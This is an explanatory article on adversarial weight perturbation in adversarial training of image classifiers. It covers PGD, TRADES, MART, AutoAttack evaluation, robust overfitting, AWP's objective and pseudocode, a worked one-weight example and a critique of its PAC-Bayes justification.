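# Adversarial weight perturbation in adversarial training, and whether its gains add to those of example reweighting

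## What is adversarial training, and why does its robustness fail to carry over to test data?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A neural network that labels photographs accurately can fail almost completely when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* gives typical accuracies of about 96% on clean images and almost zero on altered ones. Adversarial training produces such altered images while the network is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. This works in part, but much of the robustness a network acquires on its training images does not carry over to new ones.

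Researchers have tried to close that gap in several ways. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training, and reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others. Whether the gains from the two methods add up depends partly on which attacks are used to measure robustness.

### Adversarial examples and the usual test bed

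*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example for a classifier that computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y. An adversarial example is another image x′ that the classifier assigns to a different class, that lies within a distance ε of x, and that is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

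The distance is usually the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single number in the image, and the usual bound is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all the red, green and blue values at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so an attacker has 3,072 numbers to adjust. Two networks are used often, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. ResNet-18 has 18 layers with shortcut connections between layers, and many papers use a close variant, PreAct ResNet-18, which reorders the operations inside each block. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. Network size affects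 robustness, so figures from the two architectures are not comparable. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that very small networks trained against a strong attack could end up predicting the same class for every image.

### Training against an attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote standard adversarial training (AT) as a min-max problem:

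$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights (its trainable parameters), f_θ(x) for the class probabilities it computes from image x, and n for the number of training images. CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The inner maximum finds the allowed change to each image that raises this loss the most. The outer minimum finds weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. If that average came close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network on the training images.

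Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. AT approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'),y)\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the bound. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. Suppose a red value is 100, the bound is 8 levels and the step is 2. From a random start at 103, the value might go to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient changes sign because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. After k such steps (the attack is then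 called PGD-k), the altered image replaces the original in the training batch, and an ordinary gradient step updates the model weights.

Danskin's theorem justifies updating the model weights with the gradient at the attacked images if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in training. Their wide residual network, trained with seven PGD steps per image, classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Because robust accuracy depends on the attack, a figure means little unless the attack is named with it.

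### How TRADES and MART change the loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

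KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another; it is zero when they agree. AT pushes the model's prediction on the attacked image towards the true label. TRADES trains the model to predict the label from the clean image and separately penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the clean prediction is correct. Its attack also differs from AT's because it uses PGD to maximise the divergence. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD would have no direction to move in if the attack did not first add a tiny amount of random noise.

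The coefficient β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On ResNet-18, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Searching for a worst case during training is essential to this robustness. When Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier method that uses random noise in place of an attack, clean accuracy was 94.6% but robust accuracy was 0.15%.

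MART comes from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They first trained a small network with AT and set aside the 13% of training images that it misclassified even without an attack, together with an equally large group that it classified correctly. When they retrained and left the misclassified group unattacked, test robustness dropped sharply; leaving the other group unattacked hardly mattered. Adding a divergence penalty to the misclassified group helped more than adding it to the correct one. MART builds this into the loss:

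$$\mathrm{BCE}(f_\theta(x'),y)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\cdot\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

BCE, "boosted" cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The coefficient λ has the same role as β. The last factor, 1 − p_y(x), is new, where p_y(x) is the network's confidence in the true class on the clean image. The factor is 0.1 for an image with confidence 0.9 and 0.8 for one with confidence 0.2, so the same divergence counts eight times as much for the second image.

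| Method | Term that uses the true label | Penalty on changed predictions | What the training attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Cross-entropy, attacked image | None | Cross-entropy |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy, clean image | Divergence, equal for all examples | Divergence |
| MART | Boosted cross-entropy, attacked image | Divergence times (1 − confidence) | Cross-entropy |

That factor makes MART a form of reweighting, but a mild one, because it weights only the penalty, while the boosted cross-entropy counts every example equally. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) accordingly group MART with the methods that concentrate on "important" examples.

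### Why AutoAttack is a sterner test than PGD

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because an image that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. A weak attack can therefore make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced the failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the image. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

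Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the gap between the true class's score and a rival's, divided by another difference between scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Nobody has to tune the settings for a particular defence, which removes a common source of weak tests.

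Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and TRADES held up fairly well, falling from 47.04% to 44.04% and from 56.43% to 53.08% respectively, but other defences did not. For one model, robust accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

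The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Kanai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18, nearly all the methods in the group that includes MART did better than AT against PGD-20 but worse than AT against the worst case over AutoAttack's components. A gain under PGD is therefore only provisional evidence of a gain in robustness, particularly for a method that treats examples unequally.

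### Robust overfitting

A network can be much more robust on its training images than on new ones, even against the same attack. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), which introduced AWP, reports results for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with AT for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), using PGD-10 for both training and testing. At the end of training, the network's robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. This difference of 41 percentage points is the robust generalization gap. In ordinary training on clean images, the corresponding gap is below 10 points.

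Test robustness peaked at epoch 103, shortly after the scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each update) at epoch 100. After that, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. With AT and an L-infinity bound of 8/255, robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on the harder CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with a bound of 4/255. Robust overfitting also occurred with TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not remove the effect, although larger networks were more robust overall.

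The cause is still unsettled. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that a network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks, and later drops them because they also raise the score of the wrong class. Dropping them lowers the training loss but removes information that helps on new images. The authors measured less use of shared features after the peak, which fits the proposal but does not rule out other causes. They also found much milder overfitting at a bound of 2/255 than at 8/255, so the problem grows with the strength of the training attack.

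The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from near its peak robust accuracy. Choosing the peak by test accuracy leaks information from the test set, but Rice and colleagues showed that this makes little difference. On PreAct ResNet-18, they chose the stopping point with 1,000 held-out training images and reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint (saved copy of the network) chosen on the test set. They also reported that early-stopped AT matched the published result of TRADES. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* complicates that comparison, because the TRADES code also stopped early and the two groups used different training settings, including the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the model weights small. A difference of a point or two between papers may come from such settings, so comparisons within one paper's set-up are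 more trustworthy.

Because of robust overfitting, papers commonly report two figures: "best", the highest robust test accuracy at any checkpoint, and "last", the accuracy when training ends. Comparisons between methods can differ considerably between the two. Rice and colleagues tried three standard remedies for overfitting: an L2 penalty on the model weights, blanking out patches of the images (cutout), and blending pairs of images (mixup). Robust accuracy at the end of training was 44.8%, 51.2% and 50.9%, respectively. At the best checkpoints, all three were between 53.3% and 53.7%, about the same as early stopping alone. MART's advantage over AT also depends on which figure is used. On WideResNet-34-10 under PGD-20, Wang and colleagues measured 58.6% for MART against 52.7% for AT at the best checkpoint, and 57.4% against 49.3% at the last. About two of the eight points at the last checkpoint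 therefore come from MART's smaller decline late in training, and someone who stops early would not gain them.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, early stopping gave the smallest gap between training and test robustness of the methods they compared, but not the highest test robustness. This was because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images at around epoch 100. They designed AWP to keep the gap narrow while training runs its full course.

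## How does adversarial weight perturbation work, step by step?

AWP adds a second attack to each step of adversarial training. PGD first alters the images. AWP then shifts the model weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on those altered images, computes the gradient for the update at the shifted weights, and removes the shift. The finished network classifies images with its ordinary weights, without any shift.

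### From loss plus sharpness to one objective

Wu and colleagues write w for the model weights (θ in the formulas above) and ρ(w) for the quantity that AT minimises, the average worst-case cross-entropy over the training images. They wanted ρ(w) to be low and the weight loss landscape to be flat, meaning that ρ changes little when the model weights move. Let v be a perturbation with one entry for each model weight. The difference ρ(w+v) − ρ(w) is then the rise in loss caused by moving from w to w+v, and its largest value over a set V of allowed perturbations measures the sharpness at w. Adding this sharpness to the loss gives

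$$\min_{w}\Big\{\rho(w)+\max_{v\in V}\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\Big\}\;=\;\min_{w}\max_{v\in V}\rho(w+v)$$

The two sides are equal because ρ(w) does not depend on v, so it comes out of the maximum with a minus sign and cancels the ρ(w) in front. Wu and colleagues wrote the cancellation for an unspecified v and chose the worst-case v afterwards. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026), which applies AWP to classifiers of brain signals, puts the maximum inside the brackets from the start, as here.

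The ρ(w) terms cancel only because the loss and the sharpness have equal coefficients. If the sharpness had a coefficient of 0.5, half of ρ(w) would remain, and each update would need gradients at both w and w+v. With equal coefficients, one gradient at w+v is enough, and the strength of the method depends only on the size of V.

One reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* doubted that the difference properly measures flatness, because training could shrink it by raising ρ(w) instead of lowering ρ(w+v). This would be a problem if training minimised only the difference, but it minimises the sum of ρ(w) and the difference, so raising ρ(w) adds to the first term exactly what it subtracts from the second. Because V includes v = 0, the maximum of ρ(w+v) is never smaller than ρ(w), so lowering the maximum also keeps the ordinary adversarial loss down.

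### One perturbation for the whole batch

Written out in full, the objective has two maximisations inside the minimisation:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v\in V}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is inside the sum, so each image gets its own worst-case change. An attacker can treat the images separately because, in the objective, changing the pixels of one image doesn't affect the loss on another. Changing the model weights affects the loss on every image, so the images share a single v, and the maximum over v is outside the sum. Lowering a particular weight might raise the loss on a cat and reduce it on a truck, so v is chosen to raise the average loss the most.

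For this reason Wu and colleagues note that the two maximisations are not exchangeable. The obstacle is the average that stands between them. If the maximum over v moved inside the sum, next to the maximum over x′, each image would face a network perturbed specially against it, which is a different and harsher problem. (Choosing v first or all the altered images first makes no difference, as long as one v still serves the whole batch.)

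Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, compared the two versions for ordinary training, without an attack on the inputs. For a batch of N examples with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N, they define

$$R_{\text{batch}}=\max_{v}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[\ell_i(w+v)-\ell_i(w)\big],\qquad R_{\text{inst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{v_i}\big[\ell_i(w+v_i)-\ell_i(w)\big]$$

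R_inst is always at least as large as R_batch, because each v_i could equal the shared v and may raise the loss further. Perturbing the weights separately for each example therefore gives a stronger adversary, but it needs much more computation and memory. For a batch of N, it takes 2N forward and 2N backward passes (256 of each when N is 128), while a shared perturbation takes two of each. Every example also needs its own copy of the model, because each v_i is as large as the network. An attack on a CIFAR-10 image has to store only 3,072 numbers.

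The formula averages over all n training images, but in practice AWP computes v from the current batch, partly to save computation. Using the batch may also work better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied a nearly identical algorithm for ordinary training and found that one perturbation per batch of 128 improved test accuracy substantially, while one perturbation for the whole training set did not.

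### How far the model weights may move

For the input attack, a single number ε limits the change to every pixel value. AWP instead sets a separate limit for each layer l of the network, in proportion to the size of that layer's model weights:

$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With γ = 0.01, a layer with norm 50 may move by up to 0.5 and a layer with norm 5 by up to 0.05. Wu and colleagues give two reasons for a relative limit. Typical weight magnitudes differ from layer to layer, so a fixed distance that hardly affects one layer could wreck another. A layer's norm can also be arbitrary.

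Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if all the weights in one layer grow tenfold and those in the next shrink tenfold, the network's predictions stay the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to challenge several common definitions of flatness. They proved that for a minimum with any curvature, such rescaling can make the largest curvature arbitrarily high without changing the function the network computes.

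For example, suppose AWP is applied to a network with output b · ReLU(a · x), where the weights a and b are both 1. If AWP can lower each weight by at most 0.1, both can fall to 0.9, which reduces the output for a positive x by 19%. A network with a = 10 and b = 0.1 computes the same function, but the same limit lets AWP reduce b to zero, which makes the output zero. If the limit is instead 10% of each weight, AWP can reduce the output by at most 19% in either network.

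Batch normalization, which the residual networks in these experiments use, adds to the problem. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. As *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out, that layer's model weights can then grow or shrink without any compensation in the next layer. With a fixed limit on v, a network could look flatter merely because its model weights had grown. A relative limit prevents this because the allowed perturbation grows in proportion to them.

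AWP's layer-wise limit handles the simpler case in which a whole layer changes size, but it does not remove every such symmetry. In a ReLU network, the incoming model weights of a single unit can also grow tenfold while its outgoing ones shrink tenfold, without changing the network's output. This changes the layer norms, and so the allowed perturbations, by amounts that depend on the rest of the layer. Finer limits can handle this better. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes perturbations in which larger individual parameters may move proportionally further, which makes the measured sharpness approximately independent of scale.

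### One training step

Finding the exact maximum over v is as infeasible as finding the exact worst-case image, so AWP approximates it in a similar way. AWP's default training step has four parts.

1. **Attack the inputs.** Starting from v = 0, PGD-10 attacks each image in the batch, exactly as in AT.
2. **Attack the model weights.** With the altered images held fixed, AWP computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the model weights and takes one step uphill, as far as the limit allows.
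3. **Compute the gradient at w+v.** The displaced network processes the same altered images, and backpropagation gives the gradient of their loss at that position.
4. **Update and subtract v.** An ordinary descent step uses this gradient, and AWP then removes the displacement.

In pseudocode, with η₁ as the step size of the input attack and η₃ as the learning rate:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:

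    # 1. attack the inputs; the model weights are still at w
    x' = x + random noise between -ε and +ε
    repeat 10 times:
        x' = project(x' + η1 * sign(gradient of loss(w, x', y) in x'))

    # 2. attack the model weights; x' stays fixed
    g = gradient of average loss(w, x', y) in w
    for each layer l:
        v[l] = γ * norm(w[l]) * g[l] / norm(g[l])

    # 3. gradient at the displaced model weights
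    h = gradient of average loss(w + v, x', y) at w + v

    # 4. update, then remove the displacement
    w = (w + v) - η3 * h - v
```

The formula for v in the second part comes from a linear approximation. For a small v, the loss rises by roughly the sum over layers of v_l · g_l, where g_l is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer l. Each product is largest when v_l points along g_l and has the full permitted length. Putting this v back into the approximation gives

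$$\rho(w+v)\;\approx\;\rho(w)+\gamma\sum_{l}\|w_l\|\,\|g_l\|$$

To a first approximation, AWP adds a penalty on the size of each layer's gradient multiplied by the size of its weights. The rescaling described above doesn't change this product. Dinh and colleagues show that when one layer's weights grow by a factor α and the next layer's shrink to compensate, the first layer's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the two changes cancel.

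Dividing by the norm of the gradient also keeps the length of v from depending on the size of the loss. If every loss in the batch doubled, g would double and v would stay the same. Only the relative contributions of the examples affect v, because they determine the direction of the average gradient.

Wu and colleagues also describe a longer version, which takes K₂ ascent steps on v and repeats the cycle of input attack and weight attack A times. Each input attack after the first targets the network with perturbed weights. The default step size is γ/(A·K₂) times the layer's norm, and a projection shrinks v_l back to the limit whenever it exceeds it. When they varied K₂ between 1, 5 and 10 on a PreAct ResNet-18, test robustness under PGD-20 hardly changed. Two or three cycles worked slightly better than one but took much more computation. The default is therefore A = 1 and K₂ = 1, which adds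 one backward pass to the eleven that AT with PGD-10 needs.

This shortcut makes the second attack weaker than the objective requires. PGD produced the altered images against the network at w, but AWP evaluates them at w+v, where other alterations might raise the loss more. The default step therefore tends to underestimate the true ρ(w+v). When Wu and colleagues plot the weight loss landscape, they attack the images afresh at every displaced position, because reusing images made for the original network would severely underestimate the loss. But the weights move much further in these plots than in training, where γ was at most 0.01 in the main comparisons. Extra cycles help only slightly, which suggests that the shortcut does little harm at that distance.

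The published pseudocode does not explicitly state what happens to v when a new batch arrives. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) resets v to zero for every batch in its variant of the method, which computes v only from examples with small loss. The reset follows from the objective, since v is supposed to be the worst perturbation for the current weights and images.

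The same reviewer remarked that the last line of the pseudocode looks redundant, because adding v and then subtracting it leaves w − η₃h. The two forms are identical for plain gradient descent, but the longer one follows the order of operations in a program that adds v to the weights, updates them and then subtracts v. They differ slightly if the optimiser also applies weight decay while v is still added, because the decay then acts on w+v instead of w. Subtracting v matters because otherwise each batch would leave a change in the weights that raises the loss, and the descent steps would have to undo it.

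### AWP with TRADES and MART

AWP works with any loss that it can raise and then lower, so it combines easily with other forms of adversarial training. TRADES-AWP attacks the inputs as TRADES does, then uses the full TRADES loss instead of cross-entropy in both the ascent step on v and the final update. The clean and adversarial predictions in that loss both come from the displaced network. The perturbation v can therefore raise the loss by making the network worse at labelling clean images or by making its predictions less stable under attack. The coefficient β affects the balance between these two effects, and so the direction of v, but not its length.

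*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) writes TRADES-AWP as a single objective with the same layer-wise limit and builds its own method on it. The method trains on several transformed versions of each image. To save computation, it calculates v from the lightly transformed version alone and applies it to all of them. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) uses TRADES-AWP on recordings of birds, with a one-step input attack to save time.

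MART-AWP likewise keeps MART's input attack and computes the MART loss at w+v, so the confidence p_y(x) also comes from the perturbed network. The appendix of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* prints this loss with w instead of w+v. This must be a typo, because a loss that does not contain v has no gradient with respect to v, and the final update would no longer be computed at the perturbed weights.

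The same passage mentions the MART loss only for the final update and doesn't specify whether the ascent step uses it too. The general description suggests that it does, because it lists the method-specific loss as the only difference between the versions of AWP. If the ascent step uses the MART loss, MART's factor 1 − p_y(x) affects both the direction of v and the final update, whereas with plain cross-entropy in the ascent step it would affect only the final update.

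### An example with one model weight

A classifier with a single model weight is small enough to follow by hand. It has two classes, +1 and −1, and computes the score w·x. Its loss is the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes:

$$\ell(w;x,y)=\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w\,x}\big)$$

Let w = 2, and let the batch contain one example with x = 1 and y = +1. The input bound is 0.2, γ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 1. The score is 2, so the classifier labels the example correctly, with a loss of 0.127.

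The input attack looks for the x′ between 0.8 and 1.2 with the highest loss. Because w is positive and the true class is +1, a smaller input gives a lower score and a higher loss, so x′ = 0.8 and the loss rises to 0.184. AWP can then change w by up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −0.134, so lowering w raises the loss, and v = −0.2. At w+v = 1.8, the loss on the altered input is 0.213. The sharpness is 0.213 − 0.184 = 0.029.

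| Stage | Input | Model weight | Loss | Slope in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean example | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| After the input attack | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.184 | −0.134 |
| After the weight attack | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.213 | −0.153 |

AT would use the slope in the second row and move w from 2 to 2.134. AWP uses the slope in the third row, which moves the displaced weight from 1.8 to 1.953. Subtracting v, which is −0.2, then gives 2.153. AWP raises w by about 14% more than AT does because the loss is steeper at the displaced position.

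AWP treats v as a constant when it computes this slope, although the limit on v depends on w. In this example the worst v is always −0.1w, so the exact objective is the loss at 0.9w. Its slope at w = 2 is 0.9 times −0.153, or −0.138, and an exact descent step would lead to 2.138. AWP's step is somewhat longer than this exact step.

With one model weight and one example, AWP can change only the length of the step. Adding a second example to the batch, x = 0.5 with y = −1, shows the effect of sharing v. The classifier gets this example wrong because the score is positive. The input attack raises x to 0.7, for a loss of 1.620. Increasing w would raise the second example's loss but lower the first's. The slope for the second is +0.562, about four times as steep as the first's, so it determines the sign of v, which is now +0.2.

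At w+v = 2.2, the loss on the second example, which is misclassified, rises to 1.734, while the loss on the first falls from 0.184 to 0.159. This shared perturbation raises the average loss from 0.902 to 0.946, whereas a separate perturbation for each example would have raised it to 0.973. The update lowers w to 1.771, compared with 1.786 without AWP. The direction of the weight perturbation therefore depends on which examples have the steepest losses, even when all examples count equally in the average.

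## Why should attacking the model weights help when the inputs are already attacked?

AT's input attack changes each image separately, while AWP's weight attack makes one change to the weights for the whole batch. Wu and colleagues call these "local" and "global" worst cases and argue that the weight attack complements the input attack.

The two attacks partly overlap. A linear layer turns an input x into features Wx. An input change r adds Wr to the features, and a weight change V adds Vx. For any single image, these are equal when V = Wrxᵀ/‖x‖², so a large enough weight attack can reproduce any input attack on that image, though the same V affects other images differently. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a similar calculation to link weight changes to input changes, and warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks.

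AT already trains against changes to individual images, so Wu and colleagues argue that AWP helps by improving generalization. The loss on new images is a slightly different function of the model weights from the loss on the training images. If training ends at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training loss, and the valley in the test loss lies a little to one side, the same weights sit partway up its wall. In a wide valley, the same shift raises the test loss only slightly.

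### Measuring the weight loss landscape

To plot the landscape, Wu and colleagues move the model weights along a random direction d and record the adversarial loss at each distance α:

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

They draw d from a Gaussian distribution, then rescale each filter in d to have the same norm as the matching filter in the network. A filter is the block of weights that produces one output channel of a layer. At α = 1, every filter has moved a distance equal to its own norm. This normalization removes the arbitrary differences in scale that rescaling a ReLU network can create. Ten random directions gave curves of similar shape.

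PGD generates new adversarial images at every α. Two earlier studies did not find the expected link between this landscape and robust generalization, but both reused a fixed set of adversarial images made for the original network. Reusing these images makes the curve look too flat, by an amount that can vary between networks, which would make the networks harder to compare.

Recomputing the adversarial images at each set of weights does not help if the attack is weak. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied a sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses a one-step attack. This is a separate problem from robust overfitting, which is gradual and also affects training with PGD. Pan moved in a straight line from a still-robust running average of the model weights to the collapsed weights, recomputing the one-step attack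 at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value. A loss landscape plotted with the one-step attack would therefore have looked flat across the collapse.

### What the plots show

In Wu and colleagues' 200-epoch run of AT, the landscape stayed flat until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then sharpened as the robust generalization gap grew. They found the same pattern with two other architectures, two other datasets, two other learning-rate schedules and an L2 bound on the attack. TRADES, MART, early-stopped AT and a method with extra unlabelled images all had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than AT run to the end.

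Early-stopped AT had the flattest landscape but not the highest test robustness, because it had learned less from its training images. The argument from flatness concerns only the gap between training and test robustness, so a flat landscape can go with low robustness. When Wu and colleagues ran AWP with γ = 0.02, they obtained their flattest landscape and smallest gap, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images than with smaller perturbations.

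Their experiments with random weight perturbation also show that two networks can look about equally flat in these plots and differ greatly in robustness. Moving the weights in a random direction during training flattened the loss landscape only when the size of the movement relative to the weights, γ, was at least 0.6. At γ = 1, the curve was about as flat as AWP's at γ = 0.005. But such large random movements made training difficult and reduced robust accuracy on both training and test images.

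The pattern over training is also weak evidence of cause, because other things change after epoch 103, such as the training loss falling and the network fitting individual images more closely. Varying γ is a better test, and as γ rose, the landscape became flatter and the gap narrower. But AWP may narrow the gap by making the training images harder to fit, with flatness as a by-product.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

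All four reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* complained that it lacked theoretical support. The published version offers an argument from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. Let ρ now be the robust error, the fraction of images that some allowed change causes the network to misclassify. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

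$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho_{\text{test}}(w+u)]\;\le\;\rho(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big\}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here u is Gaussian noise, and P is a "prior", a distribution over model weights chosen without using the training data. The term in braces is the average sharpness. Wu and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise in every weight to a fixed fraction c of ‖w‖, the norm of the full weight vector, which makes the last term a constant. They conclude that average sharpness controls the gap. They add that an average cannot exceed a maximum, and that AWP minimises the maximum.

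The last term can be constant and still be large. If P is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same standard deviation as the noise, the divergence is 1/(2c²). (The paper writes c as α and gives 1/(2α), apparently by mistake.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless unless the last term is below 1. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, c must be at least about 0.013 for that to hold.

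That much noise is far outside the region that AWP searches. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise typically has length c‖w‖ times the square root of 11 million, or about 3,300c‖w‖. AWP's perturbation is at most 0.01‖w‖ in the main experiments.

| Noise in each weight, as a fraction c of ‖w‖ | Typical length of the noise, as a multiple of ‖w‖ | Last term of the bound (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
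| 0.000003 | 0.01 | about 4,200 |
| 0.0003 | 1 | about 42 |
| 0.013 | 43 | about 0.98 |

If the noise is small enough to fit within AWP's limit, the bound is in the thousands, which is too large to be meaningful. Getting a meaningful bound takes noise over 4,000 times as long as AWP's largest perturbation. Almost all of the weights reached by that noise lie outside the small ball AWP searches, so the maximum loss inside the ball does not limit the average loss under the noise, and the argument cannot replace the average with the maximum.

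Another difficulty is that the bound counts errors, while AWP raises and lowers cross-entropy. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, the prediction becomes wrong but cross-entropy rises by only 0.04. If an image is already misclassified, its cross-entropy can rise from 3 to 5 without adding an error. Sharpness in cross-entropy therefore does not bound sharpness in error. However, a low total loss at w + v does imply few errors there, because a misclassified image always has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.69.

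Two smaller problems remain. The prior's spread depends on ‖w‖, which training determines, although a standard correction fixes this while loosening the bound only slightly. The left side of the bound also describes a network with noise in its weights, but people use the trained network without noise. The theory gives a reason to try flattening the loss landscape, but it does not guarantee that AWP improves robustness.

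Other guarantees based on flatness have also had problems. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample to a published formula for the distance within which the loss cannot rise by more than a chosen amount. For a permitted rise of 0.0001, the formula certified a radius of 0.0299, but a change of length 0.01 raised the loss by 0.00232, about 23 times the permitted amount. The paper's corrected formula covers changes in the network's internal features. Extending it to changes in the image requires a separate limit on how fast those features can change as the image changes.

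### Flatness across many networks

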